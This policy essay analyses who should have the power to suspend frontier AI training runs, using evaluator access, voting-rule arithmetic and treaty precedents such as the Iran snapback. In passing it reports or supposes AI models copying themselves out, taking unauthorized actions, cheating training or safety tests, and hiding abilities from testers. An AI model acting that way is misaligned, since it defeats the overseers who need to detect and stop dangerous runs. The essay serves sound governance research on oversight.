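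By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, had desks and company hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

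METR takes no money from AI companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with colleagues. These terms are better than the companies first wanted. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. Both companies choose their own reviewers, so an evaluator who causes too much trouble can lose the next contract.

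Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match the commitment to employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI had still not presented its plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR and Redwood got a look at its systems in a pilot review, but neither gained a say over whether training continued.

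A contract could give evaluators more. For example, the developer could promise to pause for three days whenever the embedded team requested it in writing. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out a broader scheme in four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
- Several developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
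- One auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

The version with a shared auditor addresses Anthropic's objection about competition, because no participant gains a lead from another's failed test. It also gives every participant a reason to want a lenient test. Amodei warns that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

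### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

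None of this lets anyone outside the company stop a run. The auditor assesses controls and reports to the board. The accord gives the government no power to appoint the auditor and sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

The board committee comes closest to having the power to suspend training. A board can tell its managers to stop training, and a director who learned of the copying attempt from an auditor might insist on it. But directors answer to the company and its shareholders, and "independent" usually means independent of its managers. None of the four layers requires the company to stop training while it fixes a problem, and if the committee met every few months, a ten-week run could easily begin and end between meetings.

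The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Critics call it unenforceable because a company that dismissed its auditor's warning would break no law and face no set penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. The signatories conceded that it might make sense to write the controls into law later. No Chinese company has signed the accord, and even if developers in both countries had, B's government could not for now invoke it against a run in A.

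### Who pays for a stop

At the rental price used earlier, leaving 16,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost a developer about $8.5 million, but falling behind competitors could cost far more. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's pause could put the two on different release schedules just before those sales.

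A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that a run ends in catastrophe, V what the developer itself would lose in that case, and c what it loses by stopping. A developer that counted only its own losses would stop when

q × V > c

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and a long pause would cost it $10 billion. It would stop if it put the risk of catastrophe above 1%. If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year's output, the world would want the run stopped at a risk of 0.01%. At risks between 0.01% and 1%, the developer would continue a run that the world would want stopped. The true gap is wider, because much of what one developer loses by pausing goes to its competitors and is no loss to the world.

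These numbers are invented, and real executives consider more than money. They would also be among the victims of a disaster, which should matter to those who believe the danger is real. A developer also bears the losses from its own wrongful stops, so it has much more reason than an official to keep them short and limited to the part of the training that caused concern.

Amodei thinks that competition can also favour caution, since recruits and customers reward a company for responsible practices and its rivals then copy them. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages others to race as well. Both effects are probably real, but the pressure to race seems more relevant to a suspension, because a company gives up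 much less by copying a rival's evaluators than by copying its decision to stop.

### Whether anyone can tell

In August, outsiders could not tell which companies were pausing. Anthropic was arguing that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of the month, it revealed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because it had stopped only the riskier environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it wanted time to install monitoring and strengthen its defences. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have been misinformed for most of August.

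Embedded evaluators could solve much of this. METR's staff could presumably see whether a training job had stopped and report it. Sharing the details with another government would be harder, because Anthropic treats information about its training and computing power as a trade secret, and that is much of what a party to a compute agreement would need to check. B would also have to trust an American nonprofit that works inside an American company.

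### The reply that everyone depends on the developer

Defenders of developer control can answer that other holders would face the same problems. A technical body, a rival state or a national regulator would learn about most dangerous runs from the developer's own tests and records. If a bad result might bring an order from outside, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results mildly. OpenAI could also save a great deal of computation by monitoring less. A company that keeps the decision can look for problems without risking an outside order, because it decides how to respond to what it finds.

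This is a good reason to involve developers in any suspension procedure and to avoid punishing those that report problems promptly, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. The British institute and METR both found things that the developers had missed or had not reported, so access can make outsiders less dependent on what a company chooses to tell them. The developer's better information also doesn't settle what level of risk is acceptable to everyone else. In A, the developer could still run the tests and stop within the hour if it was worried. If it was not worried, the evaluators in its offices had the right to impose a short pause.

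## How many holders must agree before a run is stopped

An agreement could give several holders the power to suspend a run, such as both governments, or a government and the evaluators inside the developer. It must then specify how many of them have to object before the run stops. If one objection is enough, a single mistaken holder can stop a safe run, but if everyone must object, a single complacent holder can keep a dangerous one going. The right choice depends on whether wrongful stops or missed stops do more harm, and the arithmetic below shows how large the difference has to be. The error rates, probabilities and harms used are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments or evaluators misjudge a training run.

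### Two holders and two rules

Suppose two holders each object to a dangerous run with probability 0.8 and to a safe run with probability 0.05, and that they judge independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

If one objection is enough to stop a run, a dangerous run continues only when both holders miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the rule stops 96% of dangerous runs. A safe run continues only when neither holder raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the rule also stops 9.75% of safe runs. If both holders must object, the rule stops 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous runs and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of safe ones.

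| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Chance of at least one wrongful stop in 20 safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 96% | 9.75% | 87% |
| There is only one holder | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Both must object | 64% | 0.25% | 5% |

The last column matters politically because a country whose run is wrongly stopped may doubt the other's honesty. Two countries with busy AI industries might start 20 large runs in a year or two. If one objection is enough to stop a run, they should expect a wrongful stop in that time, even if both governments are competent and honest.

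A single holder, such as the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, has error rates exactly halfway between those of the two-holder rules. On these assumptions it is never the best choice, because one of the two-holder rules does better whichever error matters more. A technical body could still do better in practice if its inspectors saw more of each run and made fewer mistakes than either government.

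### When one objection is the better rule

Let p be the probability that a run is dangerous, L the loss from a missed stop and C the cost of a wrongful one. The expected loss per run is then

One objection: 0.04 × p × L + 0.0975 × (1 − p) × C

Both must object: 0.36 × p × L + 0.0025 × (1 − p) × C

The first is smaller when

0.32 × p × L > 0.095 × (1 − p) × C

At p = 1%, L must be more than about 29 times C. Of 1,000 runs, 10 are dangerous. Requiring one objection instead of two catches about three more of these but wrongly stops about 94 more safe runs, or about 29 for each extra dangerous run caught.

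The break-even ratio of L to C falls quickly as runs become more dangerous, from about 297 when p is 0.1% to about six when p is 5% and less than three when p is 10%.

The two rules differ only when one holder objects and the other doesn't. If p is 1%, a run that only one holder objects to has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If both object, the chance is about 72%, and almost anyone would want the run stopped. A negotiator can therefore choose between the rules without algebra by asking whether she would stop a run that was 97% likely to be safe.

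Many people will judge a missed stop harmful enough to justify the one-objection rule. At the rental price used earlier, an 11-day stop on 16,000 chips costs about $8.5 million, so at p = 1% the rule is justified if a missed stop would cost more than about $250 million. If a wrongful stop cost $10 billion, that threshold would rise to about $294 billion, still far less than the cost of a global catastrophe. If a missed stop cost $100 trillion (L) and a wrongful stop cost $10 billion (C), one objection would be the better rule even if only one run in 34,000 were dangerous.

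But L should include only the harm that a stop would prevent. A stop prevents very little if the developer would have found the problem before releasing the model, if a laboratory elsewhere would finish a similar model a month later, or if the developer responds to the stop with a superficial fix and trains the same dangerous model. A person can therefore believe that advanced AI may well kill everyone and still reasonably assign a modest L to any single run.

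### When the holders share evidence

Two governments that read the same test report will often make the same mistake. If they always agree, requiring one objection or two gives the same result, and either rule stops 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. If they reach a common verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, requiring one objection stops 88% of dangerous runs and 7.4% of safe ones, while requiring two stops 72% and 2.6%. The choice of rule then matters half as much as it would if they always judged independently, but the break-even ratio is still 29.

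The ratio changes when the holders share one kind of error more than the other. Suppose both rely on a badly built test, like the one A's officials blamed for the copying attempt, and so share half their verdicts on safe runs but none on dangerous ones. Requiring a second objection then protects less against false alarms, and the ratio falls to about 15. If the model can hide its abilities from every tester, the holders tend to miss the same dangerous runs. A second holder then adds less to detection, and the ratio rises to about 59.

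Sharing evidence can also help each holder judge more accurately. B might trust A's records more if B could check them, and Aarne and Petrie see this as a use for their security hardware. A could prove that a model had tried to cheat its training or its safety tests. Without proof, B might suspect that A had invented the incident to frighten its rival into slowing down. The openness in Plan A would go much further.

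More evidence will not always produce agreement. Governments could rerun the same checkpoint, get the same result and still disagree about how far to extrapolate from it to the finished model.

### More than two holders

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how an organisation should combine the judgements of fallible people. In its model, n members each vote to accept or reject a project, and the organisation accepts it if at least k approve. The model assumes that members cannot fully share what they know, so each reports only yes or no.

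The same formula gives the chance that at least k of n holders object to a run, where x is the chance that any one of them does:

h(k, n) = the sum, from j = k to n, of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × xʲ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Each term is the chance that exactly j holders object. The results below are for five independent holders with the same error rates as before.

| Objections needed | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
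|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| All five | 32.8% | under 0.0001% |

Requiring objections from two of five holders stops more dangerous runs and fewer safe ones than requiring one of two. Requiring three of five likewise does better on both counts than requiring two of two. With five holders and p = 1%, requiring two objections is best when L is between about 41 and 3,150 times C, and requiring three is best when L is between about 0.5 and 41 times C. Because these ranges are wide, people who disagree fairly strongly about the stakes could still accept the same rule.

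In the last row, any member of a five-member council can cancel a pause, so a run stays paused only if all five allow it. About two thirds of dangerous runs then continue, even if no member is trying to protect its own developers.

Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if every level must approve a project, and a polyarchy if any one unit can approve it alone. If the project is letting a training run continue, a rule that lets any one holder stop the run is a hierarchy, because it continues only if no holder objects. A rule that requires every holder to object is a polyarchy, because one holder who doesn't object keeps the run going. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

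They found that the number of approvals required should rise as projects get worse. For AI, this supports stopping runs on fewer objections as models become more dangerous. They also found that when a committee gains a member, the best number of approvals rises by less than one. So if every new member can stop a run alone, the rule becomes too strict as the group grows, and if every new member must object before a run is stopped, it becomes too lax. This holds unless one kind of error matters overwhelmingly more than the other. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, also concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

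Five good holders would be hard to find, though. Few governments can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can often use the same tests and hire from the same companies. Five evaluators who all rely on the developer's test report may be little better than one. Sah (1991) cites an engineering theorem that a system can be made completely reliable with enough unreliable parts, but points out that this takes infinitely many parts, and so infinite cost.

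Adding reviewers can also slow a decision. In a hierarchy, each level waits for the one below, which saves work when the lower levels reject a project but takes longer when they don't. A committee's members all review the project at once. A committee is clearly better for a suspension, because the run continues while the holders deliberate, and a stop ordered after training ends counts as missed.

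### The unilateralist's curse

Giving many people the power to act alone creates a bias toward action, even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several agents each estimate an initiative's value with some random error, and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The initiative happens if any one of them goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. If the initiative's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a lone agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of four agents does so about half the time.

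"The Unilateralist's Curse" also applies its argument to cases where any one agent can spoil an initiative, such as by a veto in the UN Security Council. One state's right to stop another's training run is a power of this kind, so a group of well-meaning states that each held it would stop too many runs. If a run stopped only when every state objected, too many runs would continue, because the most optimistic government would decide.

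One remedy is for each holder to demand stronger evidence before acting. B should assume that it is the only holder objecting, because its vote matters only in that case. With the earlier numbers and p at 1%, B's objection, considered without A's view, implies about a 14% chance that the run is dangerous. If A has looked independently and sees no problem, the chance drops to 3%. In a version of the model in which the true values and the errors vary equally, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four agents, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

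A government probably would not do this under pressure. An official who had just read an alarming test report would have to discount it because another country's officials were calm. The other remedies require holders to doubt their own judgment less. They could defer to a majority vote, which performs nearly as well in the model as knowing the true value, or to one member chosen in advance. The paper's playful example is to let the tallest member decide, which removes the group's bias but leaves everyone exposed to one person's errors. A technical body has the same problem, although its staff would presumably be chosen for more relevant qualities.

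Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deference. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum critique, emphasizes this concession. But most of these people published or invented something against an institution's wishes, so their cases are weak evidence about a government that wants to stop another country's project.

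### Holders with different aims

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. But A and B are rivals, so any calculation of how many holders must agree also has to account for motives.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis shows that the status quo becomes harder to change as the number of such players grows or as their views move further apart. Once a training run is under way, the status quo is that it continues. Two governments with similar views could agree to stop it fairly easily, but two with opposed views would rarely manage it, and their disputes are the ones that most need a suspension rule.

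Aarne and Petrie make a related point about changing the rules built into AI chips. If every approver must consent to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk the system accepts, and a larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant. If any one holder can stop a run, the most cautious holder determines how much risk is accepted.

The government hosting a run is the most likely to tolerate it. Suppose A never objects to runs on its own territory. If both holders must object, no run there is stopped, so a rule of joint consent amounts to national control. If one objection is enough, B decides alone and stops 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. At p = 1%, the one-objection rule is now better if L is more than about six times C. B also learns nothing from A's silence, so it has no reason to discount its own alarm.

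The rival has the opposite bias. Suppose A judges honestly, as before, but B objects to 95% of dangerous runs and 30% of safe ones because it wants to delay A. If one objection is enough to stop a run, the holders now stop 99% of dangerous runs but also about a third of safe ones, and the break-even ratio rises from 29 to about 138. The one-objection rule is therefore easiest to defend when only the host is biased and hardest when only the rival is. Each government will describe the situation in the way that favours the rule it wants.

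B may also sincerely object to a run that A honestly considers safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear of "trampling", in which a country with powerful AI would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. A model that obeys A perfectly might be exactly what B fears. B would then count letting the run continue as a missed stop, while A would call stopping it wrongful, and no safety test could settle their disagreement.

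### What a reciprocal halt changes

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a simple formula for rivalry between two countries. In the example, B's security would be

U = m(B) − ψ × m(A)

where m(A) and m(B) are the capabilities of each country's AI and ψ measures how much B minds A's progress. If A's run would add a to A's capability, stopping it gives B a gain of ψ × a, whether or not the run was dangerous.

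Now suppose that B must halt a comparable run of its own for as long as it keeps A's run stopped, and that its own run would have added b. The strategic effect on B is then

ψ × a − b

Suppose ψ is 0.8 and each run is worth 10 units. With a one-sided stop, B gains 8 units from stopping A, so it has a reason to object to every run. With a reciprocal halt, B loses 2 units. If a catastrophe would cause B to lose 1,000 units, B gains from stopping A only if it puts the risk above 0.2%. That threshold is still very cautious, but B can no longer profit from stopping a run it knows to be safe.

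*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Under the paper's proposed pattern of restraint, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses once it has gone a chosen distance beyond the safe level. A lagging state with a one-sided right to suspend runs could make the leader pause while it kept racing, and so catch up. A reciprocal halt would prevent this by stopping both states' runs.

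Reciprocity works less well when the runs are unequal. If A's run is worth 50 units and B's only 10, B still gains 30 from halting both. The United States has far more computing power than China, so China might be willing to halt its own runs to halt American ones. That incentive is weaker if Chinese developers depend on following American ones. If ψ is above 1, meaning that B would rather hold A back than make the same progress itself, B gains from halting both runs even when they are equal.

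A reciprocal halt also discourages honest objections. If B did not care about the race, it would use a one-sided right whenever it saw any real risk, since it would lose nothing by stopping A. Under the reciprocal rule, B would lose 10 units by stopping A, so it would tolerate a risk of up to 1%. A country that wanted fewer missed stops above all might prefer the one-sided right and accept some opportunism.

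Pausing both countries instead of one mainly improves incentives. In the simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. If safety research continues, the chance falls to 29% when one country pauses for 12 months and to 27% when both do, so pausing the second country lowers the risk by only two percentage points in this case. But a one-sided pause longer than 12 months lets the follower overtake, while a mutual pause keeps the gap between the countries fixed and can last longer. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are a poor guide to a ten-day stop of one run, but a stop of any length narrows the gap if only the leader stops and keeps it fixed if both countries do.

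### Disagreements about p, L and C

Much of the argument between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up is about p, the chance that a run is dangerous. Critics of Plan A dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, Semafor reports. They may be right that it isn't inevitable, but the case for the one-objection rule doesn't depend on near certainty. If 1% of runs are dangerous, the chance that at least one of 20 runs is dangerous is 18%. Someone who thinks only one run in a million is dangerous can reasonably want to require every holder to object before a run is stopped, unless L is hundreds of thousands of times C.

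Beliefs about p also affect how much control a state will give up. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher. Finke cites this estimate and thinks such strong beliefs led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have seen as an intrusion on their sovereignty. A government that feared AI as much might let a rival stop its training runs.

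The disagreement about L is partly about whether a disaster would be permanent. If society could recover from a rogue model, L might be a few hundred billion dollars. If the model could kill everyone, many people would say that no multiple of C was too high, though they would still have to show that stopping this run would help. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that the benefit of a pause can depend heavily on when the danger ends. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if the danger ends once the first country completes its transition to very powerful AI. If the second country's transition is also dangerous, the risk is 79%, almost the same as with no pause.

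States may also disagree about L because they differ on how bad losing the race would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government that finds this tolerable has less reason to stop its rival's safe runs or to protect its own dangerous ones. One that regards a safe loss as hardly better than extinction will do both.

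C, the loss from stopping a safe run, is large for anyone who expects AI to cure diseases or raise growth soon, since a delay postpones those benefits. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance need to avoid the risks involved, which is a good argument for stopping a dangerous run but doesn't make C smaller. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate C, while Finke warns that others may work to keep limits in place even after AI has become safe. A short stop also does much less harm than one that nobody can lift, so people may disagree about C because they expect different kinds of suspension.

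Some disputes that seem to be about risk are about the tests. If each holder caught 95% of dangerous runs and objected to only 1% of safe ones, the two rules would give different results for fewer than one dangerous run in ten and about one safe run in fifty. Governments that cannot agree on p, L or C could still agree to pay for better tests, because better tests would make the choice of rule matter much less.

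## What states have done with similar powers

The calculations above assume that a holder objects whenever it sees a danger. A real government may see a danger and keep quiet to avoid a quarrel, or see none and object anyway to get something from the other side. If governments mostly keep quiet, A has less to fear from B's right to stop its runs, but the right also protects B less.

No state has had a treaty right to stop another state's training run. The closest precedents are agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, several of which let one party interrupt an activity that another wanted to continue.

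### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier sanctions resolutions. It also allowed a single participant to bring those resolutions back, through a procedure soon nicknamed "snapback". *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reproduces the main clauses, which worked as follows.

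1. A participant that thought another was breaking the deal referred the matter to a Joint Commission of all the participants. The Commission had 15 days to resolve it, or longer by consensus. Foreign ministers and an advisory board could add about 20 days more.
2. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and considered the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council. This started a 30-day clock.
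3. Within the 30 days, the Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
4. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions applied again from midnight at the end of the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Imposing sanctions normally requires a resolution, so Russia or China could have protected Iran with a single veto. Under Resolution 2231, continuing sanctions relief required one instead, so the United States, Britain or France could each block it alone, an arrangement some diplomats called "reversing the power of the veto".

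The participants were not quite equal, because Germany could complain but had no veto. If Germany had complained alone, relief would have continued unless a permanent member voted against continuing it or at least seven Council members withheld their support.

One of the returning provisions was a 2006 Council order that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, at high levels, in bombs. Iran had kept enriching despite the order. The snapback could therefore restore the legal duty to stop and the penalties for ignoring it, but it could not physically stop the enrichment.

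### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Two years later, the Security Council refused its request to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. On 20 August 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach, which in Washington's view started the 30-day clock. American officials argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant, despite its withdrawal from the deal.

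Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this, writing to its president that a state that had withdrawn could not use the procedure, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, replied that it could take no further action without a consensus. The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reported that Niger, which took over in September, stood by this decision.

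The United States announced on 19 September 2020 that the sanctions were back. Secretary-General António Guterres said there was "uncertainty" about whether the procedure had begun and that the UN would not act without the Council's approval, according to an Associated Press story carried by Mamul.am. Five months later, the Biden administration withdrew the American notices in *Letter, 18 Feb. 2021, from the United States* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2021).

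This is the clearest attempted abuse among the cases here. A government tried to use a clause in a deal it had abandoned, largely to end the deal. It failed because two Council presidents and the Secretary-General declined to carry out the next step, although Resolution 2231 gave none of them the job of deciding who counted as a participant.

A's government could similarly refuse a purely legal order to suspend training by calling B's notice invalid. If the chips instead needed shared operating licences signed by B, they would lock while lawyers argued about whether B was entitled to withhold its signature.

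### The European use of 2025

France, Germany and Britain waited much longer. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the three governments referred the matter to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. Sievers and Daws note that the three reportedly hoped to save the deal, and that the participants soon extended the 15-day period without setting a new deadline.

The three notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, more than five and a half years after the referral. By then International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had verified that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and had nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, and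 the snapback with it. That deadline probably explains the timing of the notification better than anything Iran did that summer.

The Europeans also used the time before the sanctions returned to bargain. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, which it had not promised to do in the 2015 deal. On 9 September, 12 days after the notice, Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA in Cairo. The Europeans did not think this was enough, but it suggests that a credible threat can produce some concessions within two weeks.

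On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so the reversed veto made no difference. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, and the Council rejected the proposal by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

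### Was it valid?

Russia, China and Iran say that the notice to the Security Council was invalid and that UN sanctions on Iran did not return. Russia gave its reasons at a Council meeting in March 2026, according to an unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). It argued that the three European states had broken the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in October 2023. Under what lawyers call the clean hands doctrine, a state that breaks an agreement cannot benefit from the agreement's remedies. Russia also argued that the notice was void because the Joint Commission procedure had never properly begun.

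The Europeans reply that they followed the procedure "to the letter". They point out that the deal's coordinator confirmed their referral the day they made it. Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution required only a notification by a participant.

The Europeans seem to have the better argument. Sievers and Daws described the referral within days of it happening, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the procedure never began. Russia's claim that the procedure never finished is stronger, because the participants had extended it indefinitely and then did little to conclude it. The clean hands argument is too broad. A state that has put up with another's breaches for five years will usually have retaliated in some way, and if retaliation cancelled its rights, patient states would be the first to lose the snapback.

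A could make the same argument. If B had ever filed a late report on one of its own runs, A could say that B had forfeited its right to stop A's runs. No court appears to have ruled on Iran's version, and the dispute continues. In a letter of 2 December 2026, Iran again told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that nobody had authority even to report on it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

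In both 2020 and 2025, governments argued mostly about who was entitled to complain, and much less about whether Iran had exceeded the limits, because inspectors had measured that.

### Sanctions without anyone to watch them

The drafters reversed the effect of the veto for only one vote. Everything needed to make the restored sanctions work was still subject to the Council's ordinary rules, which allowed Russia and China to block those measures.

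The sanctions committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, but Russia and China blocked its report in March 2026. The American representative insisted that the committee was working, since it had approved some requests for exemptions. By September the committee had no chair and could do nothing, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Russia and China had also rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members voted for it.

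Some governments have looked for ways around this. In June, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report to the Council temporarily, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. France has suggested that a group of willing states could do the monitoring. Such a group took over after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

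No one can confirm whether Iran has obeyed the restored order to stop enriching uranium. According to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a UN official told the Council that the IAEA had lost track of material and equipment at all of Iran's declared nuclear sites after the American and Israeli attacks that began in February 2026, and that the agency judged it could not recover the missing knowledge.

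A and B could easily repeat the mistake by letting B's objection stop a run automatically but requiring both governments to agree on the inspectors. A could then formally accept the stop, reject every inspector B proposed and keep training.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, gives its members an unusually strong right to investigate each other. Any member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would use challenge inspections to look for hidden AI chips.

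The Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention can cancel a challenge inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Those members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, according to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*. The Council has 41 members, so cancellation takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. When both have seats, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to cancel it.

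The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and it may cover equipment or remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

In more than 29 years, no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though there have been many occasions to do so. American governments have publicly accused several members of breaking the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection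 instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

States have preferred milder steps. Under *CWC Treaty Article 09*, a member can ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubtful situation, and can request a special session of all members if its doubts are not resolved within 60 days. It can also question the other state directly. In October 2021, after the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent, 45 states sent Russia formal questions. Russia replied with questions of its own, and no state requested an inspection.

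This reluctance is understandable. The accused state has several days to remove evidence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can claim they cleared it. The accuser may have to reveal how it knew where to look. It can also expect a request in return, perhaps for a site the accuser would rather not show anyone. And the longer states go without making a request, the more the first one will look like a hostile act.

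A state may also leave an agreement rather than submit. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, and the next month North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that withdrawal but left in 2003, though Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Inspections that require no accusation have a much better record, evidently because governments find it much easier to use a power when using it is routine. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's bases without giving a reason. The two countries carried out more than 300 of these inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

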